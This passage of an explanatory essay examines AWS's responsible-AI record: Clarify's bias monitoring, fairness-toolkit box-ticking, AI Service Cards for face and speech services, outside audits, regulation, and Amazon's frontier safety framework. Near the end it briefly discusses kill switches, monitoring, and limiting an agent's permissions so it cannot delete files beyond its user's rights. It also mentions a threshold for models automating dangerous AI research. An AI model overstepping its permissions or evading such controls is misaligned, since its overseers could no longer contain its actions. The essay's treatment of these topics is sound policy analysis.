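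To monitor drift, the user sets an acceptable range for a bias measure, and Clarify recomputes the measure on new data, for example every hour. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval by resampling the data many times, and sends an alert only if the interval lies entirely outside the range. This prevents false alarms when there is little data. But small groups have wide intervals, so an alert about them may come late. And if the user sets the range around the value measured at launch, a model that was badly biased from the start will not trigger an alert.

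Clarify also monitors attributions. It compares the current ranking of inputs by importance with the original ranking and sends an alert if their similarity score falls below 0.90, where 1 means no change.

### Choosing the groups, and box-ticking

The user has to tell Clarify which groups to compare, so it would not have revealed the effect of hair length unless someone had added a column for it. Clarify also compares each group with everyone else. To find the gap in Sephus's marriage example, the user would have to create a column that combined marital status and employment.

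The user must also choose among many measures, 19 of them in the German case study. The menu selects a small set by default to avoid overwhelming people, so a user who accepts the default leaves part of the decision to AWS. Customers often asked which measure mattered for them. Hardt and colleagues answer that it depends on the application, and that a company needs agreement among its engineers, lawyers, policy staff and users.

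In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues tested how 30 machine learning practitioners handle such choices in a task about predicting hospital readmissions. Twenty already knew one of two free toolkits, Microsoft's FairLearn or IBM's AIF360. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, then had a tutorial on one and did a similar task about the use of medical services.

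The toolkits helped the beginners, who did not naturally discuss fairness before the tutorial but afterwards talked about unfair outputs and conflicts between measures. However, 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, running every available measure without considering what it meant and declaring a model satisfactory once certain numbers looked right. They included six of the ten beginners, four of the nine people with some experience, and two of the 11 most experienced. One participant said that fairness is "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

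The study did not include Clarify, and its percentages are rough because it had 30 volunteers. But Clarify offers the same kind of menu, so the risk very probably applies to it too. The ten participants who had learned about fairness with researchers or mixed teams all judged the measures by the use case. Some beginners said they had learned more from the interviewers' questions than from the toolkit. A company that buys a toolkit should therefore also pay for time to discuss the results.

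### Tests that fit the task

Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two of the researchers behind the work on fairness gerrymandering, joined AWS part-time in 2020. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, they write that the fairness definitions they had studied were only one part of the job. Much of the research assumes that a dataset records each person's gender, race or age. A spreadsheet of loans may include this information, but a speech recording does not, and Kearns and Roth warn against guessing a speaker's race from the sound.

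AWS compares the share of words its speech service gets wrong for speakers with different accents. This requires recordings of many ordinary speakers, because trained actors speak too clearly. The recordings also need to include different microphones and background noise. AWS asks some speakers for their race and gender so that it can compare errors across those groups too. The accent comparison should catch the fault Sephus found in a car radio, where her southern accent mattered more than any attribute a form would normally record.

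Even careful testing can't cover every use. Kearns and Roth imagine a hospital where doctors dictate notes near a new scanner that hums at a particular frequency. Errors might rise for everyone, but more for speakers with some accents than others, and AWS would have no recordings from that ward. They recommend that customers run their own tests. They also support "bias bounties", competitions in which outsiders look for groups for whom a model works poorly, which could help with causes the developers never considered.

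This supports Sephus's point that customers should test, but it is also convenient for AWS. As Kearns and Roth acknowledge, many customers buy a ready-made service because they lack the resources or expertise to build one. The same customers may struggle to test it across different accents. AWS would make testing easier by supplying test recordings and instructions with the service.

### What AWS offers in 2026

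AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the same cut-off date for Ground Truth, AWS's data labelling service, and for Model Monitor, which ran Clarify's drift alerts.

AWS tells new customers to compute the bias measures themselves with free software, and to use the open-source SHAP library for attributions. The formulas are simple arithmetic, as the company says, but Clarify was meant partly to spare customers from writing such code. Its builders had also added menus because customers kept making mistakes in the settings.

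AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends sample programs that customers can adapt for monitoring. By default, one of them sends an alert if overall accuracy falls below 80%. For bias, customers choose the groups and set their own limits. A model that was right for 95% of a 900-person majority and wrong for everyone in a 100-person minority would have an overall accuracy of 85.5%, so a customer who kept only the default would get no alert.

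AWS has separate tools for language models:

- *fmeval*, a free library, tests for toxic output, factual knowledge and stereotyping, among other things.
- *Bedrock Evaluations* scores models automatically or with human reviewers, on AWS's own prompts or the customer's. It also works for models that run outside AWS.
- *Bedrock Guardrails* filters a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it, for example to block hateful content or remove personal details.

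AWS warns that the two Bedrock products do not replace bias tests for models, such as the bank's, that make predictions from tables of data. A filter for hateful content would not detect that a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. A customer could test for this by giving Bedrock Evaluations matching prompts in each dialect and comparing the scores.

In December 2025, AWS previewed AgentCore Evaluations for agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. The service scores qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and choice of tools. To compare groups, the customer would need test tasks from each group and a separate score for each.

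## What Sephus and Amazon say companies owe the public

Even a team that tests carefully and corrects what it can will usually release a product that works better for some groups than for others. In her 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast, Sephus said that a company releasing such a product mainly owes people information.

### The argument from disclosure

Sephus accepts that most products will keep some bias, since equal error rates are so hard to achieve. But she requires that the bias not be unwanted, and she expects the seller to be open about it. The seller should state what the product is and isn't for, what kind of data it tested the product on, and how to get the best results. Customers can then decide whether and how to use it.

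Sephus once put this more loosely: "Often it's fine to have biases as long as you're transparent about it." Transparency alone isn't enough, because a lender that openly rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men still treats the women unfairly. Her other condition, that the bias must not be unwanted, rules out this case.

The fact that perfect equality is hard to achieve also doesn't show how large a gap is acceptable. In the follow-up audit to *Gender Shades*, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 21 times Microsoft's, so Amazon's gap was clearly avoidable with the technology of the time. Customers can make such comparisons only if competing companies publish results on the same test.

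### Datasheets, model cards and AI Service Cards

Sephus's 2022 slides cover several kinds of disclosure document:

- A *datasheet* describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, borrowing it from the sheets that come with electronic components. The slides ask where the data came from, whether the people in it knew and consented, and how its owners answer for the consequences.
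- A *model card* describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, proposed it soon afterwards. They asked developers to report test results separately for groups and subgroups.
- An *AI Service Card* describes a finished AWS service, including its intended uses, limits and test results.

AWS launched the first three service cards on 30 November 2022, for matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing recorded US English (AWS, 2022). In a blog post about the cards, AWS gave the example of a company that wants to transcribe a neuroscience conference. The company would learn from the card that the service handles general vocabulary, so it should add a list of scientific terms.

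### What AWS discloses about its face services

AWS's card *Rekognition face matching* covers the version current on 30 October 2024. The software finds the face in each of two pictures, converts each face into a list of numbers, and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. The customer chooses the threshold for a match. AWS suggests 95 as an example for checking identity, and 80 for tasks such as finding relatives in holiday videos.

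The only results by group come from iBeta, an outside testing laboratory, which used a threshold of 95 and six groups based on skin tone and gender. AWS reports the worst group's result on each of two measures.

| Measure | Lowest rate in any group | Errors this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of the same person that matched | 99.97185% | About 28 missed matches per 100,000 pairs |
| Pairs of different people that did not match | 99.99988% | About 1.2 false matches per million pairs |

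These are very good results. No group can score above 100%, so the groups' match rates differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. Any unfairness in this test was therefore small, at least in absolute terms.

Searching a large collection is more likely to produce a false match than comparing two pictures. At the rate for the group with the most false matches, comparing one photograph with a million pictures of other people would produce about 1.2 false matches on average, and AWS expects some collections to contain millions of pictures. AWS warns that larger collections need more care, but gives no error rates for searches.

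The card also omits the number of people tested, any error bars and each group's own rates, so a customer can't tell which group has the most false matches. The test photographs were sharp and well lit, with nothing covering the face. AWS gives no results for less controlled pictures or for a threshold of 80, although holiday videos are among the uses it describes. AWS says it also tests by age but gives no figures.

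AWS says only that its training datasets are large and varied, which doesn't answer Sephus's questions about where the data came from and whether people consented to its use. Customers can opt out of letting AWS train on the pictures they submit, but the card describes no such choice for the people in them.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* gives even less detail about groups. The service checks that a real person, rather than a mask or a video, is in front of the camera. iBeta recruited people of varied ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, but AWS reports only that all 300 genuine attempts in one test and all 250 in another succeeded. If six groups had each made 50 of the 300 attempts, the Wilson interval for each group's failure rate would run up to 7%, so the test could easily have missed a problem in one group.

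Both results are for a threshold of 50. AWS suggests 80 or 90 against sophisticated attacks, and more genuine users would fail at those thresholds. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2023) confirms that none of the 750 attacks in the second test succeeded, but leaves the error rate for genuine users to a final report. AWS also writes in the card that it takes steps to "decrease" its two success rates, a mistake that an outside reviewer would probably have caught.

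AWS's newer card, *Amazon Transcribe*, covers the speech service as of 26 May 2026 and describes the service's limits more openly. Transcribe supports more than 100 languages and regional variants, but it is most accurate in English, particularly US English, which has also been tested most extensively for fairness. AWS warns customers not to assume that other languages will work as well. This is the kind of disclosure Sephus asks for, because a company planning to use Transcribe in another language would know to test it first.

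### People who never see the card

The Transcribe card includes the example of a call centre that uses transcripts to analyse its agents' performance. If the software mishears an agent with a strong accent, as the car radio once misheard Sephus, the agent could get a poor assessment without knowing that the card exists. Even an agent who knows about the card may not be free to refuse the software.

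AWS leaves disclosure to its customers. It says Transcribe customers should tell speakers about the software "where appropriate", and face matching customers "should consider disclosing" that they use the technology. Sephus sets a broader standard in her slides, where she asks what "customers and the public" will want to know about a service's training, performance and biases.

Analytics India Magazine worried that Amazon might sell its hiring software with a warning card and leave business customers to work out the rest. The magazine was speculating, but AWS's cards do leave much of the work to customers.

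AWS's service terms already bar police from using face comparison in criminal investigations. AWS could also use those terms to require customers to notify people and let them challenge a result, rather than only advising customers.

The cards recommend human review for decisions that affect someone's rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that this may not be enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur on difficult cases, which reviewers may be unable to correct. It suggests clear standards for reviewers, and restrictions on face recognition where the potential harm outweighs the benefit.

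### The case for outside audits

A company that writes its own card chooses which test results to publish. Outsiders can find problems that it missed or left out. In 2020, researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 black speakers. On average, the systems got 19% of words wrong for white speakers and 35% for black speakers, and all five showed a substantial gap. Audits can also push companies to act, as the three companies named in *Gender Shades* did before their second test.

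Sephus seems to agree, at least in part. She credits *Gender Shades* with much of the current interest in responsible AI. Her slides list "auditing and transparency" among good practices but don't specify who should do the auditing.

AWS could reply that iBeta has already done an outside test of face matching. That is an improvement on 2019, when Amazon answered its critics with internal tests, but AWS still chose which of iBeta's figures to put in the card.

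According to the card, group results vary between datasets, so a different group might do worst on another dataset. AWS could also argue that naming the worst-performing group would therefore mislead people, but this variation is a better reason to publish several sets of results than to leave out the groups' names.

Auditors can also make mistakes or use settings that the company doesn't recommend. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, Matt Wood complained in 2019 that the available information about the audit did not include its confidence threshold. Auditors and companies could avoid such disputes by agreeing on the settings beforehand and publishing them with the results.

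### Regulating AI "like appliances"

In the 2024 interview, Sephus asked how to hold companies accountable, including startups that may one day be large. She suggested that companies, consumers and government jointly work out how to "better enforce and regulate these technologies like appliances". She didn't develop the comparison, but it implies much more than disclosure. Independent laboratories test appliances against published safety standards, so people who buy a toaster don't have to test it for electric shocks themselves. In the US, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can also seek a recall of dangerous appliances. These safeguards also protect guests who have never read the manual, much as AI rules could protect the call centre agent.

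However, a toaster works much the same in every kitchen, while a speech recogniser may fail on an unfamiliar accent or get worse for one group after an update, so a single certificate at launch would not be enough. Regulators would have to specify test data that covers the relevant groups and require new tests after updates. Customers would still need to test the product in their own conditions.

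The slides support risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the potential harm grows, and contrast music recommendations with driving. They include a call for governments to ensure that AI is used appropriately. They also describe AWS's work with standards bodies, governments that ask for help, and working groups at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Responsible AI*, AWS's current overview, also supports risk-based rules that protect civil rights while allowing innovation. Sephus's position matches company policy here, as one would expect, because she presented the slides as an AWS evangelist. The comparison with appliances seems to be more her own.

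Risk-based rules still have to divide responsibility between supplier and customer. The same face matching service can sort holiday pictures or help decide who may open a bank account. The bank can't inspect how the model was trained, so a good law would regulate the bank and also require AWS to give it test results for each demographic group.

### From six dimensions to eight

AWS divides responsible AI into "dimensions", the qualities a system should have. Sephus's slides list six, and AWS now lists eight.

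| Slides, 2022 | AWS in 2026 | What AWS means by it now |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness | Considering effects on different groups |
| Explainability | Explainability | Understanding and evaluating outputs |
| Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly |
| Robustness | Veracity and robustness | Getting correct outputs, even from unexpected or hostile inputs |
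| Governance | Governance | Good practice by both suppliers and users of AI |
| Transparency | Transparency | Helping people make informed choices |
| – | Safety | Preventing harmful outputs and misuse |
| – | Controllability | Monitoring and steering the system |

Sephus made part of this shift herself. She told ACM ByteCast that generative AI, which produces new text or images, had created a need to check veracity and to look for invented facts and copyright problems. Safety appears on her slides only in a separate list of concerns beyond accuracy. She didn't name controllability as a dimension in either source.

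Her slides warn that a team can't maximise every dimension at once, and that pursuing them may make a model less accurate. Protecting privacy can make data coarser, which may make a model harder to explain. For example, a lender that records income only in broad bands can't tell a rejected applicant exactly how much more income would have changed the decision. Transparency can create security and privacy risks, which give AWS a reason to keep some details of its models secret. But a table of error rates by group would reveal far less than the model itself.

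The slides give no method for settling such conflicts, and the longer list adds new conflicts. Transcribe is supposed to record speech word for word, but AWS filters certain sensitive words by default. This may make transcripts safer to display, but someone documenting racist abuse on a phone call may need those words.

### Amazon's promises about dangerous models

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies made voluntary promises at the White House to test models before release with outside help, report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do, and research risks such as bias. This fits Sephus's views on testing and disclosure. But the promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to Rekognition.

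Amazon went well beyond fairness in its 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework, which follows commitments it endorsed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In it, Amazon sets three thresholds for its most capable models:

- The model could enable a non-expert to reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It could enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them.
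- It could fully replace human researchers in developing models that pose severe risks.

A model reaches the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks only if it adds materially to what people can already do with public tools such as web search. Amazon tests this partly through *uplift studies*, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until the company has added safeguards and found them adequate. Amazon also promises to publish information about these tests when it launches a frontier model, for example in a service card.

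Amazon's senior leaders make the final decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on the framework while Amazon was developing it, but no outsider has a veto. Amazon is judging its own product, as it does with the service cards. The stakes are much higher here than with a poor speech recogniser, which customers can reject, because the victims of a biological attack would have no such choice. The framework also covers only models that Amazon develops, although AWS sells access to other companies' models.

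Sephus does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risks of this kind. She does not discuss them in her slides or the 2024 interview, so the framework is evidence only of Amazon's views.

Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* describes outside experts reviewing a model when automated tests suggest it has dangerous knowledge. It also reports more than 70 tools for responsible AI, more than 500 research papers that Amazon funded or published, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. These numbers show considerable effort, but not whether any product has become fairer. Customers could judge that if Amazon published error rates by group for successive versions of a product.

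### Amazon's calls for testing and control in 2026

In September 2026, as leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, Amazon said that companies should release models only when they are safe and fully tested. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) noted that Amazon did not call for a slowdown. IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a fuller version of the statement, in which Amazon's spokesperson warned of risks if the industry did not act together and expected it to work with government on protections. The report adds that Amazon invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in the models they release.

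Sephus had called for both testing and cooperation with government. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, put more weight on control in a blog post that November. *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reports his argument that companies earn trust by engineering systems to control outcomes, not by making promises about their intentions. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers need only as a last resort. He also called for stress tests and continuous monitoring, and said an AI agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it.

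Sephus's slides also recommend continuous monitoring, but they don't include the limit on permissions, which addresses a different problem. The limit can prevent an agent from deleting files its user has no right to delete, but not from serving some groups worse than others. Garman's point about promises is sound and applies to Amazon's own commitments, so outsiders need evidence that the company's tests and safeguards work.

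### The employees' letter

Some of Amazon's employees have broader objections. In November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published its *AI Open Letter* to chief executive Andy Jassy and other senior leaders. More than 1,000 employees and 4,000 outside supporters have signed it. They accuse Amazon of a "warp-speed" approach to AI that threatens democracy, jobs and the climate, and point out that its annual emissions have grown roughly 35% since 2019 despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040. They also object to higher workloads and to the company's work for immigration authorities.

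The employees say that Amazon, which supports regulation, lobbied with Meta, Microsoft and Google for a ten-year ban on state AI rules. A company can support regulation and still prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but the US had no comprehensive national AI law to replace the state rules, so the ban would have left people with less protection. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill in July 2025.

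Sephus does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter or the proposed ban. In 2024 she spoke in favour of more enforcement, but did not say whether the states or the federal government should carry it out.
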